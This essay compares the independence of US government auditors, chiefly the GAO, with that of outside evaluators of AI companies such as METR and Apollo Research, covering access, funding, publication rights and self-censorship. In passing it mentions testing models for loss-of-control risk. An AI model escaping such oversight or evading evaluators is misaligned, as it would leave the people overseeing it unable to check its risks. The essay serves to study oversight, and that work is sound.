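# Independence of Overseers of Secret Work: Government Watchdogs and AI Evaluators Compared

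## What makes an overseer of secret work independent?

Governments and companies both keep some of their work secret but let a few outsiders look at it. Governments classify weapons programmes and intelligence operations, and companies keep their designs and internal test results confidential. An overseer is a person or body that examines another organisation's work and reports on it to someone else, such as a legislature or the public. When the work is secret, the overseer sees material that the readers of its reports cannot.

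In the United States, the best-known government overseer is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress under powers set out in law. An inspector general works inside a federal agency and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. AI evaluators, a newer and less formal group of overseers, are outside organisations that test an AI company's models or examine its safety practices, mostly by contract and invitation. METR is a nonprofit that measures what advanced models can do on their own and assesses the risks. Apollo Research tests models for signs that people could lose control of them. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, does similar testing.

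Outsiders can check an audit of a town's published accounts against the accounts themselves, but they can't check a report on a classified programme or an AI company's internal records in the same way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether anyone softened or withheld bad results.

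Publishing everything would solve this problem but create others. Anthropic, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), explained that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Commercial sensitivity is a convenient reason for a company to give, but Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for AI evaluators, also accept that many safety details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. So some secrecy will remain, and readers have little to go on except who picked the overseer and what it stands to lose by giving offence. This is indirect evidence about the report, and it can mislead.

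### Five things an overseer can depend on

An overseer depends on another party when it needs something that party can refuse or take back. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, applied a test of this kind to AI evaluation projects in Africa. They treated a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while the funding lasted, but credits from a technology provider as only partly under its control, because the provider can withdraw them at its discretion.

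An overseer's independence depends first on who appoints it and who can remove it, since an overseer that someone can dismiss at will has reason to keep that person happy. GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book, sets the rules for auditors of US federal, state and local programmes. It lists the threat of replacing an auditor over a disagreement about a report's contents as a threat to independence. AI companies hold a similar power when they choose their evaluators. Reuters, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, reported experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them.

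The most familiar threat to an overseer's independence is money from the organization it oversees. Companies pay the accounting firms that audit their books, and *Accounting's Big Lie*, by the US watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), calls this a fundamental conflict of interest. METR states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which model use is measured.

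Access matters more for secret work than for ordinary work, because an overseer on the outside has almost nothing to examine. GAO has a statutory access right, a legal right to see records without the consent of the body under examination. AI evaluators mostly rely on companies' goodwill. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, told Fortune (2026) that "there's no one forcing [the companies] to work with third-party experts." Reuters reported that Anthropic had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, which makes METR an embedded evaluator, but had kept customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture off limits. Apollo Research (2026) warned that without deeper access, governments and evaluators may soon find it hard to verify companies' claims about loss of control.

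An overseer may also see everything it needs but lack permission to publish. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for its evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its approval before they publish. That approval right lets the company block an entire report, whereas a right to demand redactions would only let it remove specific information.

Dependence on future work or employment is the hardest kind to see, because it can influence an overseer without anyone making a threat. GAO gives the example of an audit team member who enters job negotiations with the body under audit. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. Organisations can be in the same position as the job-seeker. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in Anthropic's lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons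 in one of the company's risk reports. According to Reuters, Anthropic will consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review. This isn't evidence that SecureBio has softened anything, but it is writing about a company that will soon decide how much more it may see. Adan and colleagues draw on 2021 work by Meredith Whittaker to describe the general pattern, in which researchers who depend on industry infrastructure face implicit pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardise their future access.

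The five can add up, so GAO tells auditors to weigh threats together as well as individually. It also matters whether one party holds all five. A government auditor may get its budget from a legislature, its records from an agency and its next job from neither. Anthropic, by contrast, chose SecureBio, gives it access, approves its report and decides on its next engagement.

### The Mexico Declaration as a yardstick

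National audit offices, also called supreme audit institutions (SAIs), have the most developed standard for independence, the *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019). INTOSAI, their international organisation, endorsed the Declaration in 2007, and the 2019 edition amended the preamble and otherwise made only editorial changes. *What is SAI independence?*, by INTOSAI's development body, IDI, treats the Declaration's eight principles as the benchmark for audit offices. The table matches the principles to the five dependences. This matching is an interpretation, since INTOSAI did not write the principles with these categories in mind.

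| Principle | Main requirements | Dependence it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal framework | Legislation spells out the office's independence in detail, and the law works in practice | None directly; it gives the other protections legal force |
| 2. Independence of the head | A process independent of the executive for appointment and removal; long, fixed terms; immunity for acts done in the normal course of duty | Appointment and removal |
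| 3. Broad mandate and full discretion | The office chooses its subjects and methods; its staff avoid close relationships with the bodies they audit | Access, as to which subjects the office may examine; future employment, weakly |
| 4. Unrestricted access to information | Timely, direct and free access to all necessary documents | Access |
| 5. Right and obligation to report | No restriction on reporting results; a report at least once a year | Permission to publish |
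| 6. Freedom over content, timing and publication | The office decides what its reports contain and when they appear, within any legal reporting requirements | Permission to publish |
| 7. Follow-up | The legislature or the audited body's board reviews recommendations; the office checks what became of them | None |
| 8. Financial and managerial autonomy | The office manages its own budget and can appeal to the legislature for more | Money |

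INTOSAI's criteria are weakest on future work or employment. Long fixed terms help a little, because a head with years left to serve has less reason to worry about reappointment, and the warning against close relationships helps a little more. But INTOSAI set no rule on the jobs that auditors later take with the bodies they audited. This gap may be tolerable for a national audit office, which has a permanent mandate and does not need an agency to invite it back. An AI evaluator that depends on one engagement after another does need to be invited back, and future work is arguably where evaluators' independence is most at risk.

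The Declaration is also difficult to apply to secret work because it has no provision on classified or confidential information. INTOSAI simply calls for access to all necessary documents and freedom to publish. A reader can use the principles to see that someone has restricted an overseer, but not to decide whether the restriction was justified.

In theory, a contract could reproduce most of the seven principles other than the requirement of a legal framework. A company could promise an evaluator full access, a long term and freedom to publish. But the company could decline to sign the next contract, while an agency cannot opt out of a law. That seems to be the largest difference between the two kinds of overseer, though it is easy to overstate. Laws can fail, which is why INTOSAI requires the framework to work in practice as well as on paper. INTOSAI also conceded in the Declaration that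 state institutions cannot be absolutely independent, and that no audit office met all the detailed provisions. It is therefore more useful to ask how far an overseer falls short of the ideal, and on which principle, than whether it falls short at all.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

All of this concerns an overseer's circumstances rather than its conduct. GAO makes a similar distinction by dividing independence into two parts. Independence of mind, or independence in fact, is the state of mind in which an auditor works without being swayed by influences that compromise professional judgment. Independence in appearance is the absence of circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed third party to conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised.

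Removing all five dependences would not guarantee an impartial report. An official with a fixed term and a generous budget may still be timid, or may like the people under audit. GAO's list of threats includes familiarity, which grows out of long or close relationships, and bias from political or social convictions. Both can affect an auditor who depends on no one. Conversely, an evaluator working under terrible terms may still report everything it finds.

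GAO considers a threat to independence unacceptable if it could affect the auditor's judgment, or if it would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to conclude that the auditor's objectivity had suffered. The second test can count against an honest auditor, but GAO uses it because nobody else can inspect an auditor's state of mind. GAO also asks its own analysts and auditors to attest to their independence biweekly, according to *Updating Government Auditing Standards*. These attestations have some value as reminders and as statements for which someone can later answer, but they still rely on the auditor's word.

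When work is secret, readers must rely more on whether the overseer appears independent, but they have less information to judge that by. GAO's test assumes an informed third party. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI companies typically grant access to non-public information through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A reader who does not know whether the company held an approval right cannot judge how independent the evaluator appears, let alone how independent it was.

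The label "third party" is also a poor guide to an evaluator's independence. People in the field often use it for any outside evaluator, but *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), reserves it for researchers without a contract and classes contracted evaluators as "second-party". By that definition, much of what companies describe as third-party assessment is second-party work. Anthropic's own conditions are that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should avoid financial or operational dependence. Equity is easy to check, but operational dependence is harder for embedded evaluators to avoid because they work on the company's premises and use its hardware.

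### Self-censorship and what resembles it

A dependent overseer might find something bad and keep quiet about it. An overseer censors itself when, for fear of the consequences, it omits or softens a finding it was free to report. Kováts and Rónay's *Self-censorship in academia*, a study for the Council of Europe, similarly describes self-censorship as happening in the absence of formal obstacles, and includes moderating one's speech against one's own preferences as well as staying silent. An evaluator that changes "the safeguard failed" to "the safeguard could be strengthened", knowing that the first is accurate, has therefore censored itself even though it left nothing out.

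The same gap in a published report can have other causes. The company may have censored the report by using an approval right to block a finding that the evaluator wanted to publish. The evaluator was then not free to report, and the company is responsible (as perhaps is the evaluator, for signing the contract). The case is harder to classify when an evaluator drops a finding from its draft because it expects the company to refuse approval. The company's power explains the omission, but the company never used it, so there is no record of a refusal. This is probably best called self-censorship, because the evaluator made the decision, although a different contract would have prevented it.

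An overseer has a good reason, unrelated to its own prospects, to cut a passage that would show an attacker how to get around a safeguard. But commercial pressure affects what is treated as a legitimate secret. Reuters reported that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to assessing a model's risks, and that this leads to disputes over redactions. If the overseer may disclose that it redacted a passage, readers can at least learn that something was removed. METR may publicly question Anthropic's redactions as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

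Overseers also change drafts because the drafts were wrong. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions, and INTOSAI likewise expects audit offices to consider the views of the audited body. The reason for a change distinguishes correction from softening. An overseer should revise a finding if the company produces a log showing that a test malfunctioned, but not merely because the company is displeased.

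Finally, the overseer may never have found the problem. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, quote a definition that the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo proposed in 1981: audit quality is the joint probability that an auditor will both discover a breach and report it. Written out,

P(discover and report) = P(discover) × P(report, given discovery).

Suppose one overseer discovers 90% of serious problems and reports half of those, while another discovers half and reports 90% of those. Each brings 45% of the problems to light, so their readers see the same thing, but the two overseers need different remedies. The second misses half the problems, so it needs better access, more time or more skill. The first needs protection from whatever it fears, because it withholds half of what it discovers. More access would help it little, since even if it discovered every problem,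 it would bring only 50% to light.

When a company censors, redacts or corrects a report, it tends to leave records, such as refusals and marked-up drafts, though outsiders seldom get to read them. A published report may omit a problem because the overseer missed it or because it was suppressed. Finding out which would require the overseer's working notes or an account from someone who was there.

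## How is the GAO protected from the agencies it audits?

GAO belongs to Congress, while nearly everything it audits belongs to the executive branch, which the President heads. An agency that dislikes a GAO report therefore can't dismiss the auditors, cut their budget or order a rewrite. This separation dates from the Budget and Accounting Act of 1921. The Act also gave the President the budget office now called the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and Congress created GAO as a counterweight to it, according to *GAO*, a 2008 history by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff. The one large exception to the separation is that the President nominates the head of GAO.

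### Choosing and removing the Comptroller General

The Comptroller General heads the GAO, under rules in the U.S. Code's *Money and Finance* title. When the post falls vacant, ten members of Congress form a commission to recommend candidates. They are the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate, the majority and minority leaders of both chambers, and the chair and senior minority member of one oversight committee in each chamber. The commission must recommend at least three people, and the President may ask for more names. The President then nominates someone, whom the Senate must confirm.

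Until 1980, the President chose a nominee for Comptroller General without a list of candidates. *It's Time to Reform the Appointment Process*, from the think tank R Street Institute, argues that the 1980 reform did not go far enough because the executive branch still picks its own auditor. R Street prefers the system Congress adopted in 2023 for the Architect of the Capitol, another official who works only for Congress. A congressional commission appoints the Architect by majority vote, and neither the President nor the full Senate has a role.

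The commission's influence over the President's choice depends a good deal on custom. The code does not require the members to agree on a list, nor does it expressly require the President to choose from one. The National Taxpayers Union's *Selecting the Next Comptroller General*, a guide written with POGO, recounts how Presidents Reagan, Clinton and Obama all waited for recommendations and then picked a name from them, even when the members did not agree on a list. Under Clinton, each party sent its own list, and he chose David Walker from the Republican one. Under Obama, the Democratic members sent names without Republican agreement. He passed over the candidate whom Republicans considered too partisan and nominated Gene Dodaro, a career GAO official.

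The Comptroller General serves a 15-year term, which is longer than any President can stay in office. The U.S. Code forbids reappointment, so nobody can offer a second term as a reward.

Congress can remove the Comptroller General by impeachment or by joint resolution. A joint resolution requires notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and the only permitted grounds are permanent disability, inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance, or a felony or conduct involving moral turpitude. The President cannot start either process, but a joint resolution needs his signature or enough votes to override his veto. The President has this role because Woodrow Wilson vetoed an earlier version of the 1921 law, objecting that it would have let Congress remove the Comptroller General on its own.

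The Supreme Court addressed the consequences of this arrangement in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). Under a deficit-reduction law, the Comptroller General reviewed proposed spending cuts and reported to the President, who then had to order the cuts the Comptroller General specified. Several members of Congress and a union of federal employees sued. According to FindLaw's case summary, the district court reasoned that only Congress could remove the Comptroller General, and that Congress may not keep the power to remove an officer who carries out executive functions. The Supreme Court also held the procedure unconstitutional, because Congress may play no direct role in executing the laws.

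The Comptroller General answers to Congress and can't give orders to the executive branch. GAO may conclude that an agency has spent money illegally, but it has to leave the remedy to Congress or a court. OMB has lately stretched this limit into a broader claim that GAO has no authority over the administration because it is part of the legislative branch (Heller 2026, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*). OMB is right that GAO can't command agencies, but GAO can still inspect them because Congress has legally required them to hand over their records.

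### Getting the records

Section 716 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Availability of information and inspection of records*, gives GAO its statutory right of access. Every agency must provide the information the Comptroller General requires about the agency's duties, powers, activities, organisation and financial transactions, and the Comptroller General may inspect the agency's records to get it. The section also sets out a procedure for when an agency withholds a record.

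1. GAO waits a "reasonable time" for the record. The code does not define this in days.
2. The Comptroller General sends a written request to the head of the agency, citing the legal authority for the inspection and the reason for it. The head has 20 days to respond and must describe the record and explain why the agency is withholding it.
3. If GAO has not had a chance to inspect the record within those 20 days, the Comptroller General may file a report with the President, the Director of OMB, the Attorney General, the head of the agency and Congress.
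4. Once another 20 days have passed, the Comptroller General may sue the head of the agency in the federal district court in Washington. If the court orders the agency to produce the record and the agency disobeys, the court can punish it for contempt.

At least 40 days therefore pass between the written request and a lawsuit, and the lawsuit takes even longer. An agency that only wants to delay a finding can largely succeed by using up this time.

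GAO cannot sue over activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or over records that another statute specifically exempts from disclosure to it. The President or the Director of OMB can also block a suit by certifying two things within 20 days of GAO's report: that the record falls under the Freedom of Information Act exemption for either internal government memoranda or law enforcement records, and that disclosing it could reasonably be expected to substantially impair the operations of the government.

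The certification has some safeguards, since the President or the Director of OMB must make it personally and give Congress and GAO a complete explanation. But auditors often need internal memoranda to learn why an agency did something. GAO also audits OMB, and the code makes no exception for disputes over OMB's own records, so the Director could refuse GAO a record and then block the lawsuit over it.

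GAO must keep any record it gets as confidential as the agency would have to, and its staff face the same statutory penalties for unauthorised disclosure as the agency's staff. But the section doesn't authorise anyone to withhold information from Congress. Congress, GAO's main reader, may therefore be able to see material that the public can't.

### *Walker v. Cheney*

The Congressional Research Service described GAO's power to sue agencies as "rarely used". The best-known attempt to use it went badly. In 2001 a presidential memorandum set up the National Energy Policy Development Group, headed by Vice President Dick Cheney. David Walker, then Comptroller General, sought the group's records and was unable to get them. He issued a demand letter, and when that didn't work, he sued.

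The district court dismissed the case in 2002 because GAO lacked standing. Under the Constitution, a plaintiff has standing only if it has suffered a concrete injury of its own. A company that loses money to an unlawful regulation can usually show such an injury. An auditor has more difficulty because it seeks documents on behalf of someone else and loses no money without them.

The court ruled that GAO lacked standing, not that Cheney was entitled to keep the records. This was arguably worse for GAO than losing on the records themselves. A ruling that the records were protected would have denied GAO one set of documents, while the ruling on standing cast doubt on whether it could take any agency to court. Agencies have less reason to meet the 20-day deadlines if GAO cannot sue them.

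GAO did not appeal. Other judges did not have to follow a single district court's ruling, whereas a defeat on appeal would have bound the court where GAO has to bring these cases. But without an appeal, the doubt remained for years. In 2008 Representative Henry Waxman and 18 other House committee chairs introduced a bill that would in effect have overridden the decision, but Congress did not settle on an answer until January 2017.

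The GAO Access and Oversight Act of 2017 added a paragraph to section 716 that authorises the Comptroller General to obtain the agency records needed for the job, "including through the bringing of civil actions". It also requires courts to recognise this authorisation until Congress repeals it. The Act makes clear that Congress wants GAO to be able to sue, but standing is a constitutional requirement, which Congress can't waive by statute. An agency could still argue that GAO lacks standing because it has suffered no injury, so the Act probably improves GAO's chances but doesn't guarantee that a court would hear the case.

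GAO still relies heavily on agencies' willingness to cooperate. Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees GAO, said in November 2026 that OMB had refused to cooperate with various GAO audits. FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn't be a White House 'lackey'* called such refusals a common tactic across the Trump administration. Judging by the record so far, an agency that refuses can reasonably expect that GAO won't sue, or won't win if it does.

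### Who controls the text

Agencies can read GAO's reports before the public does and object to them, but they can't stop them. The U.S. Code's *Availability of draft reports* lets GAO give an agency more than 30 days to comment on part of a draft only if the agency shows that it needs the time and the Comptroller General decides that a longer period is likely to make the report more accurate. It also bars GAO from delaying a report because the agency has failed to comment. By contrast, a company with the right to approve an evaluator's report could block it by not responding.

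GAO decides what to do with an agency's comments on a draft report. If the comments lead GAO to make a significant change to a finding, conclusion or recommendation, the final report must state the change and the reasons for it. Members of Congress can also compare the draft with the final report, because while an agency has the draft, GAO must give it on request to the committee or member who asked for the work. If nobody in Congress asked for the work, GAO must give the draft on request to the two main oversight committees.

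These rules make it easier to tell whether GAO changed a finding to correct an error or to placate the agency. A reader of a GAO report can see that a finding changed after the agency objected, and can judge the stated reason. The rules don't cover changes GAO makes before it sends out the draft, so a team that toned down a finding because it expected the agency to object would not have to disclose the change.

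### Dependence on Congress for money

Congress sets GAO's budget every year, and the agencies GAO audits have no say over it. Congress also sets much of GAO's work. The Comptroller General may begin an evaluation without being asked, but must do one when either chamber orders it or a committee with jurisdiction over the programme requests it. Orice Williams Brown, the acting Comptroller General, told a House subcommittee in 2026 that "our priorities are the Congress' priorities."

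Congress controls GAO's budget, and cut it by 25% over fiscal 1996 and 1997. The cut followed hearings and proposals for change in the mid-1990s, which the Congressional Research Service traces partly to criticism of GAO's "perceived orientation", meaning political slant. It was the deepest part of a longer decline, in which GAO lost 39% of its staff between fiscal 1992 and 1998. Funding later rose from $358 million in fiscal 1998 to $507 million in 2008, but GAO had only about 3,100 staff in 2008, compared with 4,324 in 1995.

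Something similar nearly happened again in fiscal 2026, when House appropriators proposed a cut that FedScoop's *GAO's IT division has been 'hard hit' by departures* put at 40%. Congress instead kept the budget roughly flat, at about $812 million. This figure is calculated from MeriTalk's *GAO Pledges Fraud Battle, Tech Advances With Higher 2027 Budget*, which reported that GAO's $860 million request for 2027 was 5.9% above the 2026 level. GAO still lost almost 200 employees after the funding fight, many of them through early retirement and paid departures. Brown warned that the losses could delay the start of new work.

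Congress has not yet set GAO's budget for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The House Appropriations Committee advanced a bill in May that would cut it by 25%, to roughly $610 million if the cut is measured from the 2026 level. Senate Republicans published a draft in November that would give GAO the full $860 million. A stopgap law holds spending largely at 2026 levels until 11 December, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), and by late November the Senate had not passed any of the year's spending bills.

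GAO enforces the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which restricts the President's power to withhold money that Congress has appropriated. The Comptroller General may sue to have such money released. The House bill would cut GAO's funding and, as Heller reported, allow such suits only with specific authorisation from Congress. The Senate draft does not restrict them in this way.

In September 2026 GAO found that the administration had acted illegally when it cancelled about $810 million in spending without the approval of Congress. Russell Vought, the Director of OMB, responded that GAO had become "hyper partisan" and that Congress had recently tried to cut GAO's budget for that reason, according to RedState's *Schumer Melts Down After Trump Ignores Democrats, Makes Long-Awaited Move* (2026). Vought was not a neutral source on Congress's motives, and legislators may sincerely believe that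 GAO is too large. But if he was right, an official whose office GAO audits had allies in Congress who were willing to punish GAO for its findings. GAO's separation from the executive branch gives it little protection when one party controls both that branch and Congress and dislikes what the auditors report. The Mexico Declaration would let an audit office that is short of money appeal to the legislature, but that doesn't help if the legislature wanted the cut.

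### The vacancy since December 2025

Dodaro's term ended on 29 December 2025, and Brown has been acting Comptroller General since the next day. The code provides for an acting head during a vacancy but sets no fixed term for one. How long Brown stays depends on when the President nominates someone and when the Senate acts on the nomination.

President Trump waited almost eleven months before nominating Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, on 16 November 2026. By then, an election had determined that Republicans would lose control of the Senate in January. Krawzak (2026), in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*, called the choice of a top OMB official to lead GAO unprecedented. Ueland works for Vought, who has said that GAO "shouldn't exist".

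Critics object first to how Ueland was chosen. Peters and Senator Lisa Murkowski, a Republican, said the commission had never met. Walker and Dodaro, former Comptrollers General, wrote that the law requires the commission to develop a list jointly. But RedState, a partisan outlet citing Roll Call, reported that the commission's six Republican members had sent the White House three names, including Ueland's. Democratic leaders complained that they were given less than 24 hours to submit their own.

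The code partly supports the White House, since it does not contain the word "jointly". Obama also received a list from only one party. It is less clear whether six members who never met with the other four count as the commission that the code requires. Senator James Lankford, a Republican who supports Ueland, thought that the White House had followed the letter of the law but was not completely sure that it had followed the spirit. That seems about right, and it shows how much of the protection depended on the custom. Dodaro's selection in 2010 took a year and included interviews with 13 applicants, and the Senate confirmed him by unanimous consent.

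The other objection is to Ueland's position. *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News, quotes him telling senators that he was not "a plant, a stooge, a lackey for anybody". He may mean it, and the law would help him keep his word. If confirmed, he would hold office until 2041. Even if Trump chose him for his loyalty, neither Trump nor Vought could then dismiss him or legally control what he did.

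But a Comptroller General who wanted to help the White House could publish every report as usual and never go to court. The Daily Beast's *Trump's Last-Minute Scramble Sparks GOP Fury*, citing the New York Times, reported that GAO was investigating around two dozen matters involving the administration's spending. Senator Susan Collins, a Republican, noted that only GAO has the authority to sue when the administration violates the impoundment law, and the Comptroller General decides whether to use that authority.

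The appearance of partisanship could also harm the GAO, however Ueland would act in office. In an open letter, 540 former GAO employees warned that if one party sees the GAO's leadership as partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss." They thought career staff could keep doing rigorous work and still lose the credibility that makes it useful to Congress.

The Senate committee approved Ueland's nomination 8 to 7 along party lines on 1 December 2026, as FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote* reported. The full Senate had yet to vote. Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, was keeping the nomination out of a package that the Senate planned to approve in a single vote, according to Heckman's (2026) *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee*.

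Even if confirmed, Ueland might not serve the full 15-year term. Bobby Kogan of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that Democrats could remove Ueland in 2029 if they held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, as Talking Points Memo's *GAOing Very Strongly* reported. They would need one of the listed grounds, but "inefficiency" and "neglect of duty" are loose terms, and Congress would be the first to interpret them. If the Senate does not confirm Ueland, Brown could be in charge for some time, since the last two vacancies each took roughly two years to fill.

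## Do legal rights of access hold when the work is classified?

The law that gives GAO access to agency records makes no general exception for the intelligence agencies, but it bars GAO from suing over designated intelligence activities. So when the Justice Department decided in 1988 that GAO had no right to intelligence information, GAO had little chance of getting a judge to rule on the question.

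### The 1988 opinion

In June 1988 GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, began a case study of Manuel Noriega, the military ruler of Panama. It wanted to know how US agencies had gathered information about his illegal activities and what part it played in policy towards Panama. GAO was interested in intelligence files, law enforcement files and records of internal deliberations. According to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988), officials tried to get GAO to narrow the request, and GAO declined. The National Security Council, the President's foreign policy staff, then asked the Justice Department whether the administration had to cooperate.

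The Justice Department's *Investigative Authority of the General Accounting Office* (1988) gave two reasons why GAO's right of access did not hold. The first relied on GAO's statute, which lets it evaluate "a program or activity the Government carries out under existing law". The department took this to mean work that Congress had set up by statute, and argued that foreign policy comes instead from the President's own powers under the Constitution. The objection was fairly narrow, because the department accepted that GAO might have a claim if it tied its request to a particular statute, such as one on foreign aid or arms sales.

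The department's second, much broader reason was the Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980, which requires the executive branch to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees informed. The department concluded that Congress meant these committees to be its only route to intelligence information, which would exclude GAO. It relied mostly on the Act's history. President Carter had called the new system "comprehensive", and according to a Senate report, the Act would cut the number of committees receiving certain reports from seven to two.

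That history is good evidence that Congress wanted fewer committees to receive intelligence reports, but much weaker evidence that it wanted to reduce its own auditor's powers without mentioning the auditor. Another difficulty is that the resolutions creating the two intelligence committees expressly preserved other committees' authority to review intelligence activities that affect their own work. Frederick Kaiser of the Congressional Research Service raised this point at a hearing published as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Government-Wide Intelligence Community Management Reforms* (2008).

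Congress asked GAO to check whether agencies had properly answered requests for documents about the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to fund Nicaraguan rebels. The Justice Department refused on behalf of the whole executive branch, using the same two arguments. GAO (1989) answered that its authority covered any activity carried out under existing law, with limited constitutional exceptions. It added that it planned to study how agencies had handled the requests, which did not require it to obtain confidential intelligence. GAO seems to have had the stronger argument, but the agencies kept the documents, and GAO told the committees that it could not finish the work.

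### From Noriega's file to staff vacancies

The 1988 opinion was about some of the most sensitive material a government holds, but agencies later refused GAO much more ordinary information. Walker (2008), in *Intelligence Reform*, told senators that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which leads the intelligence agencies, had refused to give GAO data on security costs for the 2006 Winter Olympics in Turin. GAO had received the same type of data for earlier Games. *GAO Access to Intel Obstructed by 1988 OLC Opinion*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that favours a larger role for GAO, reported that the FBI used the opinion in 2010 to block a review of its counterterrorism programme. Gene Dodaro, then acting Comptroller General, complained that agencies were extending the opinion to subjects GAO had long audited, such as vacancies in the FBI's Counterterrorism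 Division.

Agencies also refused requests by saying they had to protect "sources and methods", the people and techniques they use to get intelligence. In 2001 the CIA was the only agency to decline to take part in a GAO survey of computer security, and it would not discuss the subject with a House subcommittee even in closed session. Steven Aftergood, who ran the FAS project on government secrecy, gave the 2008 hearing a better example of how broadly an agency can apply the phrase. He had obtained a declassified document showing that the CIA's 1963 budget was $500 million. When he asked for the 1964 figure, the CIA told him that releasing it would endanger sources and methods.

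Other agencies took a different approach to the same law, so GAO's access depended heavily on which agency it asked. The Defense Department, which contains more intelligence agencies than any other department, instructed its staff to cooperate fully with GAO. Walker told the hearing that much of the intelligence community cooperated with GAO and that the problem lay with specific agencies.

### Did GAO have enough cleared staff?

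In 2008, GAO had staff qualified to handle secrets, so an agency could not reasonably turn it away for lacking them. As of March that year, 1,000 of GAO's 3,153 employees held Top Secret clearances, according to FAS (2008), citing a GAO letter to the Senate. Of those, 73 were also cleared for "sensitive compartmented information", the category that covers much intelligence material. Walker said that to his knowledge nobody at GAO had leaked classified information since its founding in 1921.

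Seventy-three people could not have audited all the intelligence agencies, which then numbered 16 and spent more than $40 billion a year on national intelligence alone. Aftergood thought auditing them all might take an organisation the size of GAO. But by his rough count, Congress was relying on about 50 intelligence staffers of its own. GAO could have more than doubled the number of cleared people available for the job without hiring anyone, if it took its staff off other work. Walker believed he had enough cleared staff to do more, depending on how many requests arrived.

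GAO received very few requests. For many years, the intelligence committees had generally not asked it to review the CIA or similar agencies, and Walker had more requests from other committees than he could meet. He called the intelligence committees "part of the problem". Aftergood suspected that both the committees and the agencies wanted to keep their relationship exclusive.

A more respectable argument for exclusivity came from Mike McConnell, then Director of National Intelligence. He warned in 2007 that GAO might start reviews on its own initiative or for other committees, according to FAS's *GAO Seeks Greater Role in Oversight of Intelligence*. The intelligence committees could then lose track of oversight they were supposed to direct. This concern supports routing GAO's work through those committees but does little to justify keeping GAO out. Walker had asked his counterparts in other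 major industrialised countries about their practice. All of them audited intelligence agencies, though most said they typically did so only at the request of their intelligence committees.

### The 2010 law and ICD 114

In early 2010 the House passed an intelligence bill that would have reaffirmed GAO's authority over the intelligence agencies, and the Obama White House threatened a veto. Dodaro replied that neither the wording nor the history of the intelligence oversight law supported the administration's view, according to testimony to a House subcommittee by Kel McClanahan (2024), a lawyer who has campaigned for GAO's access and sued to obtain some of the relevant documents. The Senate Intelligence Committee dropped its own version of the provision under White House pressure and said the matter needed further study, according to *Clapper Embraces GAO Intel Oversight, SSCI Doesn't* (Aftergood,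 2010).

The compromise appears in the US Code's *Information access by the Comptroller General of the United States* (2021). Congress told the Director of National Intelligence, one of the parties to the disagreement, to write a directive on what GAO could see, in consultation with the Comptroller General. The Director can amend the directive at any time, again after consultation. The Comptroller General may send comments to Congress but has no veto. The directive must be consistent with both GAO's existing access law and the National Security Act, whose oversight provisions the Justice Department had read as excluding GAO, so Congress left the original disagreement unresolved.

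The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (ICD 114) took effect on 30 June 2011. It begins with a policy of cooperating with GAO "to the fullest extent possible" and sorts information roughly as follows.

| Information GAO wants | What the agency should do |
|---|---|
| Finished intelligence reports relevant to a review; information on running a government-wide programme; public information | Generally provide it |
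| Information within the intelligence committees' purview, for an audit of "core" activities: collection operations, analysis and its techniques, counterintelligence, and intelligence funding | Generally withhold it |
| Information for requests unrelated to audits of core activities | May provide it, case by case |
| Intelligence sources and methods; information related to covert action | Withhold it |

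Agencies must also consider legal restrictions and the executive branch's "confidentiality interests", which the directive does not define. But they may not deny GAO access categorically, or withhold information solely because the national intelligence budget pays for the programme. The FBI had used that argument to keep GAO away from most of its counterterrorism posts. The ban on categorical denials is harder to interpret, because the directive also tells agencies to withhold whole categories of information.

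Before refusing a GAO request, an agency must look for another way to meet it. If it still refuses, it must give GAO a written justification and send a copy to the Director's office. GAO can ask for more senior people in the agency to consider the dispute, but the directive provides no appeal outside the agency. If the agency still refuses, GAO's realistic option is to complain to Congress.

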